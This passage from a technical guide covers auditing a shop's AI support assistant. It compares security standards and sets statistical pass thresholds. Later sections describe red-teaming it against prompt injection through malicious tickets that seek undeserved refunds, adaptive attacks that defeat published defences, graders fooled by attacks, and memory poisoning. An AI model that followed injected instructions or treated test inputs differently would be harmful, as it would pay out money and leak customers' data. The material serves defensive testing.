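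The ratings for specificity and testability are judgements, and individual entries vary widely. AISVS and EN 304 223 complement each other better than the table might suggest. EN 304 223 covers staff training, suppliers, incident plans and data disposal, while AISVS specifies what the software must do when an agent tries to send money.

### When catalogues overlap

Using several catalogues adds work. If the shop adopted all of EN 304 223 and all of AISVS, it would have to gather evidence for 263 items. At two hours each, that would take one person about thirteen weeks, some of it spent describing the same control twice. The Secure Controls Framework, which combines requirements from many sources, has 1,534 controls.

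Duplicate work would be a small problem if overlapping requirements really meant the same thing. Often they don't. Consider how four catalogues treat a person's power to stop an agent:

- ETSI recommends that designers "incorporate and maintain capabilities to enable human oversight".
- A draft from HITRUST, an American certification organisation, requires that people can evaluate the model's outputs before relying on them and can intervene in its actions if necessary.
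- Secure Controls Framework's *Human-in-the-Loop & Escalation* requires human review, with clear escalation paths, for high-risk or ambiguous actions.
- The AISVS draft blocks a privileged or irreversible action until somebody approves it.

Suppose the shop delays every refund by ten minutes and lets staff cancel it during that time. This would satisfy ETSI and arguably HITRUST, because a person can intervene. It would fail the AISVS draft, because the refund goes out if nobody acts. Under the Secure Controls Framework, the result depends on whether a refund counts as high-risk.

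Mappings, tables that link an item in one catalogue to related items in another, can reduce duplicate work. In April 2026 OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and four other bodies formed MOSAIC to coordinate their guidance. The announcement, SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), describes a shared taxonomy on the open-source platform OpenCRE that links terms and controls across standards. It also claims that fragmentation leads to "real incidents", but its evidence is a survey in which 27 per cent of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their staff's skills, not to fragmentation. The complaint that people get conflicting answers is easier to believe, and one of the members' first tasks is to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean.

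An auditor who relies on a mapping between sets of requirements can still reach a wrong conclusion. A summary table in ETSI's TS 104 033 maps its requirements for AI platforms to ETSI's older baseline for consumer devices. It pairs the baseline's requirement to store sensitive security parameters securely with a clause on stored data. That clause requires only that the platform can back up and recover its configuration, so a platform could meet it while storing its passwords in plain text.

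Mappings from controls to threats need the same care. A table from RAND, an American research institute, lists excessive agency among the threats that an organisation can reduce by letting only authorised users reach the model. That is sensible for the internal products RAND has in mind, but every customer of the shop is an authorised user, so the control does nothing about malicious tickets. A mapping is a good way to find evidence that might satisfy two requirements, but the auditor still has to read both before counting the evidence towards each.

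### One baseline, or requirements fitted to risk?

If everyone used one baseline, customers could compare suppliers directly, and a small company without a security specialist would know what to do. A fixed list also limits self-deception. A supplier that chooses requirements from its own risk assessment partly decides what it will be judged against, and it is more likely to rate a threat as low when it would have to pay for the control. The same objection can be made to ETSI's allowance for cost and risk tolerance.

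One reason to fit requirements to risk is to avoid waste, since a chatbot that gives out opening hours doesn't need cryptographically bound approvals. A more important reason is that a requirement in the wrong place can make a system less safe. According to *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sending every action of an agent to a person for review "produces rubber-stamp approvals". The shop's staff already hurry through drafts, and if they also had to approve 300 small refunds a day, they would probably miss a large fraudulent one. A uniform baseline also can't cover a system's unusual features, such as the shop's tool that pays out cash.

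An organisation determines its AISVS level mostly from facts such as whether customers use the system or whether it handles personal data, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than choosing controls freely. But the levels are coarse. A chatbot that gives out opening hours and an assistant that issues refunds would both belong at Level 2 because both deal with customers.

How far a risk-based selection of requirements can be trusted depends on who makes it and who can see the reasons. A sensible rule is that whoever selects the requirements may freely add to the baseline based on the threat model, but may remove a requirement only with a written reason that someone other than the system's owner has accepted. This costs more than following a list and makes suppliers a little harder to compare, but customers can see where a supplier departed from the baseline.

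### The choice for the support assistant

The shop takes EN 304 223 as its baseline and adds AISVS requirements at Level 2 for the assistant's tools and data. The assistant fits all three of OWASP's descriptions of a Level 2 system, since it is in production, serves customers and processes personal data. The shop doesn't use NIST's overlays, because they don't exist yet and would assume a security programme the shop doesn't have. It might reconsider if it had an American government customer. If the shop later wants a certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, it will have to add whatever that scheme requires.

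The AISVS draft requires a person to approve privileged actions, including financial transfers, even at Level 1, the lowest level. The assistant issues refunds of up to 50 euros on its own, so on a strict reading it fails Level 1. The shop could have staff approve every refund, but they might approve them without checking. Or it could argue that a small refund isn't a privileged action as long as the refund tool has its own checks and a daily limit. A daily limit of 1,000 euros, for example, would also cap the day's losses from fraud through the tool at that amount.

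The second option is defensible, but the shop should record it as an exception. An auditor may reject the argument, and then the shop can't claim the level until it changes the tool.

Ten of the shop's requirements, in its own words, might look like this:

| Requirement | Source | Force or level there | Attack path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each account the assistant uses has only the permissions its function needs; record searches return only the ticket writer's data | ETSI 5.1.2-6 | Shall | Leak of another customer's details |
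| Code outside the model restricts which tools the assistant may call and with what values, and blocks anything else | AISVS draft 9.6.1 | Level 1 | Undeserved refunds |
| No refund above 50 euros goes out until a person approves it | AISVS draft 9.2.1 | Level 1, with the exception for small refunds | Undeserved refunds |
| The approver sees the recipient, the amount and all free text in full | AISVS draft 9.2.2 | Level 2 | Undeserved refunds, leaks through the refund tool |
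| Each ticket has a maximum running time, number of tokens and cost | AISVS draft 9.1.1 | Level 1 | Floods of long tickets |
| The assistant's keys and passwords change every 90 days | OWASP v1.0-C9.4.3 | Level 3 in the draft, in a longer form | Misuse of a stolen key |
| Help articles and prompts are under version control, and only named staff can publish changes | ETSI 5.2.1-2 | Shall | False help article |
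| A log records every change to the system prompt and model settings | ETSI 5.2.4-3 | Should; the shop makes it mandatory | Stolen staff account |
| The shop repeats its security tests after every major update | ETSI 5.4.1-2 | Should; the shop makes it mandatory | All paths, when the system changes |
| The shop assesses the host's security before signing or renewing the contract | ETSI 5.1.2-7 | Shall | Intruder or employee at the host |

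Several of these requirements are stricter than their sources. ETSI lets the shop decide which permissions a function needs, and OWASP leaves the schedule for changing keys open. The shop specifies both because its threat model justifies doing so. It accepts the rule on keys, although the draft placed it at Level 3, because changing a key takes little effort. It leaves out the draft's Level 3 rules for large groups of agents because it has only one agent.

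The shop should also require independent security testing and log analysis, which ETSI only recommends. Independent testing is harder to afford, so the shop could pay for it before launch and whenever it gives the assistant a new tool, and have its own staff run the tests in between.

Neither catalogue fully covers an intruder who logs in with an employee's password, because the defence against this is mostly ordinary account security. The shop therefore also needs a general baseline, such as OWASP's older Application Security Verification Standard for web applications, on which AISVS is modelled. It should also record the version of every catalogue it uses, because OWASP is already preparing AISVS 1.01, and a requirement the shop meets today may have a different number or stricter wording by the time of an audit.

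## Turning a requirement into a measurement

Several of the requirements the shop chose still leave a decision to the auditor. For example, one requires that record searches return only the ticket writer's data, but it doesn't specify whether the shop fails if the auditor finds one search in 5,000 that returned somebody else's order. The shop and the auditor need to settle this before the test, because afterwards each will know which answer suits them.

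### From a law to a number

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out the steps. An organisation starts from sources such as laws, standards and internal policies, and combines the demands that apply to its system into one document. It names the relevant quality dimensions, broad headings such as privacy or robustness, and identifies the risks under each. For every risk, it writes a requirement or plans some other mitigation. It gives each requirement a metric, meaning a quantity with a unit, and usually a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. Finally, it defines the measurement by specifying the tools and data that produce the number. Each item refers back to an earlier one, so an auditor can trace a result back to the law behind it.

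An annex works through the chain for an invented company whose assistant resembles the shop's. It reads support tickets, summarises them and suggests replies.

| Step | ETSI's example |
|---|---|
| Source | Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act |
| Quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Risk | The assistant puts names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs |
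| Requirement | No clear-text personal data in answers or logs |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% |
| Measurement | A model that recognises names and a search for patterns such as email addresses, run over logs and sampled outputs every week and after each deployment |
| Result | 0.3% for July 2025, "pass" |

The requirement allows no personal data at all, but the threshold allows it in one output out of 200. ETSI gives two reasons for this. Zero is often impractical because scans raise false alarms, and the company's engineers had documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. One threshold shouldn't cover both false alarms and real leaks, because a false alarm exposes no personal data and a person can quickly dismiss it. If the two are combined, nobody can tell how many real leaks the company is prepared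 to accept.

The metric should also count only personal data about someone other than the ticket writer. A polite reply begins with the customer's name, so a scan for any personal data would flag nearly every reply. The shop's software can exclude the writer's own data by comparing each name and address it finds with the writer's record.

### Does 0.3% show that the assistant complies?

ETSI's example gives the rate but not the number of outputs scanned, and the verdict depends on that number. Suppose the company scanned 1,000 outputs and found three leaks. Another 1,000 outputs from the same assistant might contain one leak, or seven. The company wants to know the true rate, which is the share of outputs it would find leaks in if it could sample forever.

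It can start by asking how often a worse assistant would do this well by luck. Let m be the number of leaks to expect in 1,000 outputs, so that a true rate of 0.5% means m = 5. If leaks are rare and independent of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k of them as e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Adding the probabilities for zero, one, two and three leaks gives:

P(three or fewer) = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

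For m = 5 this is about 27%. An assistant exactly at the limit would therefore do this well in more than a quarter of tests, so three leaks are weak evidence that the true rate is any lower. Now raise m until the probability falls to 5%, which happens at m = 7.75. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.78%. (The exact binomial calculation gives 0.77%.)

This figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the highest true rate at which a result this good would still occur at least 5% of the time. Because 0.78% is above the threshold, the test hasn't shown that the assistant complies. It also hasn't shown that the assistant fails, so the company needs more data.

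Twelve leaks in 4,000 outputs is also a rate of 0.3%. The same calculation, with thirteen terms in the sum, gives m = 19.4 and an upper bound of about 0.49%, just below the threshold, so this result does show compliance at the 95% level.

| Leaks found | Outputs needed to show a rate of at most 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 949 |
| 3 | 1,551 |
| 12 | 3,889 |

The first row follows from the rule of three: if a test finds no failures in n attempts, the upper bound is about 3/n. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of an industry body that certifies login devices, also refer to this rule. The company should fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps scanning until some row of the table gives a pass, it has many chances to pass by luck, and the 5% no longer holds.

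The stricter rule can fail systems that meet the requirement. An assistant with a true leak rate of 0.3% would pass a test of 1,000 outputs only about one time in five, because the rule allows just one leak in a sample that size. It would pass 58% of the time with 4,000 outputs and more than 90% with 10,000. The plain comparison in ETSI's example can pass systems that don't meet the requirement. An assistant with a true rate of 0.7% would stay within the 0.5% limit in about 30% of tests of 1,000 outputs. An auditor who works for the people whose data might leak should prefer wrongly failing a system to wrongly passing one, and the company can reduce the risk of a wrongful failure by paying for a larger sample.

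The bound also depends on assumptions that may be false. If one faulty help article caused all twelve leaks, they are closer to one event than to twelve, and the true uncertainty is larger. If the company scanned everything the assistant wrote in July, the July figure has no sampling error, but the company still needs the bound to draw conclusions about August. The company can also learn little about deliberate attacks from a sample of ordinary tickets.

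The main text of the ETSI specification requires organisations to identify known sources of uncertainty and recommends documenting the variation, for instance with confidence intervals. The example in the annex does neither, so a company that copies it will leave out the information about uncertainty that determines the verdict.

### What the scan misses

So far the calculation has assumed that the scan finds every leak. Suppose it finds only 80% of them. The company then has to divide the measured rate and its upper bound by 0.8. The rate rises from 0.3% to 0.375%, which is still under the limit, but the upper bound rises from 0.49% to 0.61%, so the company no longer passes. To pass with 4,000 outputs, it could have at most nine detected leaks instead of twelve.

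The company can only estimate the "fifth", for example by planting 100 known leaks and finding that the scan catches 80. A scan that catches only 72% of leaks would still catch at least 80 in about one test in twenty, and with that figure the bound on the leak rate rises to nearly 0.7%. Planted leaks may also be easier to find than real ones. A pattern search that recognises an ordinary email address can miss one written as "anna at example dot com", and an attacker might ask the assistant to write it that way.

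False alarms are much easier to deal with than misses. If the scan flags twelve outputs, someone can read all twelve in a few minutes and strike out the harmless ones. Misses are among the 3,988 outputs that the scan didn't flag, and finding them means reading a large sample by hand.

If a testing tool contains AI, ETSI requires the uncertainty assessment to cover the AI component. The name-recognising model in the example is such a component, but the example doesn't include its error rate. An auditor should ask for the error rate before looking at the leak rate.

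### Rewriting a requirement that nobody can test

The requirement in the ticket example covered one kind of event. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 is much harder to measure because it requires AI systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure.

The provision doesn't specify which attacks the system must withstand, so no test can be complete. "Withstand" also has at least three reasonable readings: the attack never succeeds, it rarely succeeds, or it succeeds but does little harm before someone stops it. An auditor who takes the first reading fails the shop after one successful prompt injection. An auditor who takes the third might pass it on the same evidence, because the refund tool has a daily limit.

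The shop can replace the provision with statements about its own system, one for each of the three things the provision mentions.

| Part of the provision | Requirement for the support assistant | How the auditor settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected inputs | The ticket software sends empty tickets, tickets over 20,000 characters and attachments it can't open to a member of staff, without calling the model | Inspection: read the rule in the code, then submit one ticket of each kind |
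| System failure | If the model or the refund tool stops responding, refunds stop and the employee on duty gets an alert within five minutes | Performance: switch off each component five times and time the alerts |
| Adversarial attacks | Malicious tickets from the shop's documented test collection cause an undeserved refund in less than 1% of attempts, at 95% confidence | Statistics: draw 1,000 attempts at random and allow at most four successes |

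Inspection suits requirements about whether something exists or how it is configured. An auditor can check once that a log of prompt changes exists, and repeating the check a thousand times would add nothing. For a performance requirement, the auditor needs an instrument, such as a clock, and a limit to compare the reading with. The auditor needs statistics when the same test can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, as it does with most language model output. The "four" in the last row comes from the same calculation as before, in which four successes in 1,000 give an upper bound of 0.92% and five give 1.05%.

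More than one of these methods can apply to the same requirement. Ten alerts that all arrive in time are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The auditor accepts ten drills because the auditor can also read the alert's code. The language model can't be checked this way, so tests of it need far larger samples.

Together the three requirements cover less than the provision. They don't cover a forged help article, for example, and the result for malicious tickets applies only to the kinds of attack in the collection. The shop should keep a list that links each requirement to the part of the provision it stands for and names the parts that no requirement covers. Without it, an auditor could find all three requirements met and report that the assistant withstands attacks.

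### Who sets the threshold

In TS 104 008, ETSI makes the auditee, the organisation under assessment, responsible for setting the criteria. The organisation must justify each threshold by the system's intended use and context and refer to the applicable risk classification. An outside auditor, if there is one, verifies or formally accepts the criteria. ETSI also lets the organisation accept a risk, which removes it from the assessment. A company can therefore improve its results without changing its system, by raising a threshold or accepting the risk it handles worst. The auditor's acceptance of the criteria may matter more than any later work the auditor does with the measurements.

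A certification scheme can set the limits itself. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023) lists limits of 15% at one level and 7% at a stricter one for spoofing attacks, such as a fake fingerprint. Every vendor must meet the same limits, and accredited laboratories run the tests. This works because fingerprint readers all do much the same job. Support assistants differ in what they can access and how much they can pay out, so a common limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others. ETSI expects European standards written for the AI Act to supply some thresholds, which would take part of the decision away from the companies under test.

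Until then, it is probably best to base a threshold on the harm that would result if the system only just met it. Suppose the shop's assistant drafts 10,000 replies a month. At ETSI's threshold of 0.5%, fifty of them would contain somebody else's data, and the shop would have to rely on hurried staff to notice. If the shop can tolerate one such draft a month, the threshold becomes 0.01%. By the rule of three, it would then need 30,000 drafts without a single leak to show that it complies, which is three months of the assistant's output.

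This is a reason to meet the requirement in another way. The shop has already chosen to limit record searches to the ticket writer's data, and the auditor needs only an afternoon to check the database permissions that enforce that limit. A smaller statistical test is then meant to catch problems the design doesn't prevent, such as personal data in a help article. In general, the rarer a failure has to be, the less a shop can prove by sampling and the more it depends on controls an auditor can inspect.

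The 1% limit for malicious tickets is defensible only because other controls cap the losses. A thief who sends 200 tickets and succeeds with 1% of them gets two refunds, worth at most 100 euros in total, and the daily limit restricts the losses if the success rate is higher. The shop has no such cap for leaks of other customers' data, so a 1% limit there would be far too high.

### What auditors found in practice

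Since 2019, the testing and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA has worked with university researchers in Linz on an audit catalogue for machine-learning systems. It has used the catalogue on several systems in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the mistakes the auditors kept finding.

The catalogue requires a definition of the system's operating conditions, risk-based minimum performance requirements, and a statistical test on independent samples from those conditions. The definition includes written instructions for drawing the sample, so that an outsider could repeat the test. For the shop, the instructions would state which months, languages and kinds of ticket to include, and in what proportions.

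Their worked example has the same structure as the leak test. A classifier must be right more than 90% of the time, and it scores 94%. With 100 test cases, that score isn't enough to show that it meets the requirement, because a classifier that was right exactly 90% of the time would score at least 94% about 12% of the time. With 200 cases, that chance falls to 3%, and the classifier passes. Schweighofer and colleagues report that developers often had test sets too small for confident conclusions, left out the statistical test, or based it on wrong assumptions.

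Some developers also put images from the same video into both the training set and the test set, so the model had in effect seen the answers. Others tested difficult operating conditions only by simulating them with image filters, never under real ones. Developers also overlooked the risk that users would deliberately attack the system. Some never tested their input filters separately, so nobody could tell what the filters contributed. The shop could test its filter by running the malicious tickets once with it and once without it. If the assistant resists 99% of attacks in both runs, the filter adds little protection against them.

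Schweighofer and colleagues also warn about running many tests on the same data. If a system is exactly at the limit, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, and over ten independent tests the chance of at least one wrong pass is 40%. They recommend stricter levels for the individual tests to keep the overall risk down. The size of the problem depends on how the verdict is reached. If the shop must pass all ten requirements to get a certificate, any requirement its system fails to meet would have to wrongly pass its own test, so the chance of a wrongful certificate stays at 5% or below. The risk is greater when one pass is enough. For instance, the shop could repeat a failed test with fresh samples every week and show the auditor only the week it passed, so the auditor should ask for the results of every run.

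The catalogue's requirements on attacks focus on inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Schweighofer and colleagues leave data poisoning, attacks on privacy and misuse of language models to future work. They also state that the scheme is neither accredited nor part of the official assessment under the AI Act. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) criticises the catalogue for not being public, which prevents other auditors from using it directly. Buyers also can't check the individual criteria, although they can read about the method.

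The work is also difficult for the companies under audit. According to *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), an earlier paper on the catalogue, most serious providers know that they need such tests, but documenting them well enough for certification is about as much as even advanced developers can manage. Small companies would probably need help.

### An international standard in draft

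ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) may eventually give auditors a common method. Its third part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical tests of robustness, the ability of a system to keep performing when conditions change. ISO/IEC still list this part as under development, and the members' vote on the draft reached its closing stage on 28 April 2026.

The draft requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment, justify them in writing and test each part of the system's domain against its own threshold. They must test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones. However, a developer who sets no threshold at the outset may set one later in light of a baseline measurement, and may end up requiring whatever the system already achieves.

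For direct tests, in which the tester disturbs an input and checks the response, the ISO/IEC draft defines a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. It requires no confidence bound or minimum sample size, so three failures in 1,000 would pass a 0.5% threshold, as they do in ETSI's annex. An auditor who uses the draft should add a confidence bound.

The shop could use some of the draft's methods to test requests from honest customers. It could take 1,000 genuine refund requests, swap neighbouring letters at random to imitate typos, and count how often the assistant's decision changes. The draft offers less for malicious customers. Its short clause on adversarial robustness describes measuring how often a system misclassifies inputs after changes up to a fixed size. That makes sense for images, where an attacker alters pixels too slightly for a person to notice.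 But a ticket with injected instructions isn't a slightly altered honest ticket, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between the two.

### What a single score hides

A buyer who receives forty results will want one number. Suppose the shop scores itself out of ten on each of ten requirements. It gets full marks on nine and zero on the refund limit, because the tool's code accepts any amount. A competitor loses one point on every requirement. Both score 90 out of 100, though only the shop might pay 5,000 euros to a customer who asks cleverly. Doubling the weight of the refund limit lowers the shop to 82% and leaves the competitor at 90%, so whoever chooses the weights can determine which company looks safer.

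Even one metric can hide a failure in this way. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a system that inspects metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. It could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. Likewise, the shop's twelve leaks in 4,000 replies might all come from the 400 tickets that contained forwarded emails, where the rate would be 3%. Testing such groups separately takes larger samples, because 400 replies, even with no leaks, would be too few to show a rate of at most 0.5%.

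A score can still help the shop track its progress from month to month if the method stays the same. The shop and the auditor should agree in advance that some failures, such as a missing refund limit, are each enough for a failing verdict. They should also report each rate with its sample size and upper bound.

Once a certificate depends on a number, people have a reason to improve that number, whether or not the system becomes safer. ETSI's leak rate is easy to lower without preventing leaks because its denominator includes log entries. Twenty leaks in 1,000 replies is a rate of 2%, which fails. If the assistant also writes 9,000 harmless log entries, the rate drops to 0.2%, which passes. This can happen even without dishonesty, if a developer turns on detailed logging for good reasons. A less sensitive scan would also lower the rate, as would an assistant that answered every ticket with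 "a colleague will reply soon". The shop should calculate separate rates for replies and logs, test the scan on planted leaks, and report how many tickets the assistant actually handled.

Test collections become less reliable for a similar reason. Once developers have seen the malicious tickets, they can add a filter or a line in the system prompt that recognises those tickets and little else. Schweighofer and colleagues want the development team never to be able to inspect the test data. A small shop could come close to this by leaving part of the collection with an outside tester who writes new tickets for each audit. If attacks succeed 0.4% of the time with the old tickets and 6% of the time with the new ones, the auditor should base the verdict on the 6%.

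## Testing the system against attackers

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a defined test that achieve their goal, and it depends on the attacker as much as on the assistant. An assistant might resist nearly every malicious ticket in a public collection, but a patient tester could still get past it within a week. A 1% limit on successful malicious tickets therefore means little unless the shop also specifies who writes them.

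### Designing the test

The shop and the auditor should describe the attacker and agree on the rules before anyone sends a ticket. For the refund path, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Choice for the refund path |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| Access | A customer account with real orders; the attacker sends tickets and reads the replies |
| Knowledge | The system prompt, the refund rules and a description of every filter |
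| Budget | 1,000 tickets from the shop's collection, 5,000 automated attempts and ten days of a skilled tester's time |
| Success rule | The dummy payment account records a refund that the order data doesn't justify |
| Stopping point | The testers have used the whole budget |

Access and knowledge are separate choices. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see a model's weights and internal calculations, those who see its outputs with probability scores, and those who see only the finished text. The shop's customers see only the text, and so do its testers, because the host keeps the weights.

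The testers should still know how the defences work, even though the shop's customers haven't read the system prompt. A real attacker has months to find out by trial and error what a tester must learn in ten days, and a former employee may know it already. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it, and against 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

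The testing budget should reflect what an attacker stands to gain. If the refund tool pays out up to 1,000 euros a day, an attacker could spend several hundred euros on automated attempts and still make a profit. A test with fifty handwritten tickets would imitate an attacker who gives up much sooner.

The shop can look up tests that match its attack paths in the *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* (Srivastava), whose version 1.0 dates from November 2025. OWASP divides the tests into four groups: application, model, infrastructure and data. The application group has separate tests for prompt injection (AITG-APP-01), indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02), leaks of sensitive data (AITG-APP-03) and the limits on an agent's behaviour (AITG-APP-06). A malicious ticket could count as direct or indirect injection, particularly if it contains a forwarded email, so the shop should run both tests. OWASP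 still lists the guide as an incubator project, its label for young projects, so the shop should record which version it used.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) uses the term "test oracle" for the mechanism that determines whether a test case has passed. For refunds, the best oracle is the payment record. The assistant may write that it has issued a refund without calling the tool, or call the tool without mentioning it, so a tester who reads only the replies may count refunds that never happened or miss ones that did. Testers often have a second language model grade the results because this is cheap. Nasr and colleagues found that such graders can be unreliable because attacks can fool them too, and checked their successful attacks by hand.

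Whether an attack counts as a success can also depend on timing. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a November study of agents that browse the web, an attack on a defence that raises alarms succeeds only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. The shop needs a stricter rule. An alarm that nobody reads until morning doesn't stop a payment, so the attack should count as a success whenever the money leaves the account, even if an alarm came first.

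Draft replies are harder to judge because there may be no record of the right answer. ETSI's report describes two techniques that help:

- In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If the tester adds text to a refund request without changing any fact about the order, the assistant's decision should stay the same.
- In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two systems and examines every disagreement. The shop could compare the assistant before and after a model update, although a weakness that both versions share would not show up.

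ETSI also warns testers to make sure that the system isn't designed to recognise test inputs and treat them differently. The shop could accidentally create a similar problem by putting "TEST" in the dummy payment account's name. If the model can see that name, it may behave differently than it would with a real customer.

The ETSI report covers only the machine-learning component, not integration testing, and most of its attack techniques make small changes to images. The shop can use the report's terms and cautions, but it has to design its own tests for the refund tool.

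### Knowing when to stop

Testers of ordinary software often stop once their tests have run through enough of the code. ETSI describes similar measures for neural networks, such as the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate, but considers them insufficient on their own. The shop also can't see the neurons of a rented model. Its simplest stopping rule is a budget that it sets in advance and reports with the result. If a requirement says that something must never happen, one confirmed successful attack is enough to fail the system, but it may still be worth testing further to find other weaknesses.

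An automated attacker may find nothing because it isn't working. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, tested a published program that is supposed to improve its attacks by learning from the target's responses. For most combinations of model and defence, the program's score stayed at exactly zero, so the scores gave no indication of which attempts were closer to working. The paper concludes that a failed run of this kind "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

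An auditor can check for this problem by first running the program against a copy of the assistant with its defences switched off. If the program fails there too, its failure against the defended assistant is very little evidence that the defences work.

### Fixed tests, automated attackers and people

A fixed test set contains the same attacks every time, while an automated attacker generates new ones. An adaptive attacker, which can be a program or a person, uses the target's responses to improve the next attempt.

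| Method | Finds | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Known attacks, and changes since the last test | Attacks written for this particular system | Building the set; each later run is cheap |
| Automated attacker | Wordings that work against this assistant | Weaknesses that require an understanding of the business | Skilled set-up and many thousands of model calls |
| Skilled tester | Unexpected combinations of tools, data and refund rules | Rare failures that appear once in thousands of attempts | Days or weeks of expert work |

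Nasr and colleagues compared these methods on twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. For each defence, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and gave it ample computing power. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the twelve, although the rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero.

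For example, two defences that use the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request had allowed as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that classify text as safe or malicious, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

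The researchers who measured these rates were trying to break each defence and used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates don't show which defence is best. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests can also be much smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Auditors should therefore expect adaptive attacks to succeed more often than fixed ones, but they can't know how much more often without testing.

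Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage because it sets hundreds of people against one program. An organisation that hires a single tester shouldn't expect the same result. Automated attackers have probably improved since October 2025, because the language models behind them have.

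Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that an automated attacker's thousands of successes may all be versions of one attack. An auditor should therefore ask how many different kinds of attack succeeded. Automated attacks can also be expensive. One well-known method that Nasr and colleagues describe makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps to produce a single short attack text, which would cost 2,560 euros at one cent per query.

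The shop could run its fixed set of tests after every change, use an automated attacker before each audit, and have a skilled tester attack the assistant before launch and whenever it gets a new tool.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

Suppose each malicious ticket has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tickets succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 39% for 50 tickets and 87% for 200. An assistant that only just meets the shop's 1% limit will therefore probably pay out to anyone who sends 200 malicious tickets.

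The shop can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, even without improving the model. If it stops automatic refunds for an account after five suspicious tickets, the chance of at least one success falls to about 5% per account. The attacker could open more accounts, but each would need a paid order before the refund tool would accept a request.

Real attack attempts are seldom independent. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 86% after ten, and success within 200 would have been practically certain. Some scenarios were probably easy for the attacker, while others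 resisted every attempt. Assuming independence can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures becomes more dangerous with each attempt. Measuring the success rate after 1, 10 and 200 attempts is therefore better than calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

Suppose the automated attacker makes 5,000 attempts and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.06%. At that rate, someone who sent 200 tickets would have an 11% chance of getting at least one refund. The bound also assumes that future attacks will resemble the 5,000 tested, but real attackers have good reason to try different ones.

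*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how badly this assumption can fail. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, or about 4% if the ten runs of each scenario count as one because they mostly repeat the same result. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this particular system and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. The firm's result may still have been accurate for the 72 scenarios it tested.

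As with leaks, an average success rate can hide a weakness to one kind of attack. If the shop's 1,000 tickets consist of 50 kinds of attack with 20 tickets each, ten successes give a rate of 1%. But if all ten belong to the same kind, an attacker who discovers it will get a refund about half the time. The auditor should report the rate for the most successful kind alongside the average, and test that kind again with a larger sample.

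### Testing actions as well as words

A model that gives harmless answers in a chat window may still misuse a tool. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* explains that agents introduce threats that tests of a single exchange don't cover, because agents take several steps, choose tools, pass messages to other agents and keep information for later. It lists threats such as unauthorised tool use and poisoning an agent's memory.

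The shop's tester should record every tool call during a test, with all its values, as well as the assistant's reply. The tester should look for searches unrelated to the ticket and for personal data in the free-text field of a refund. If the assistant saves notes about customers, the tester should also send an ordinary ticket some days after a malicious one, because an instruction stored in a note could take effect long after the first conversation, even if that conversation looked harmless.

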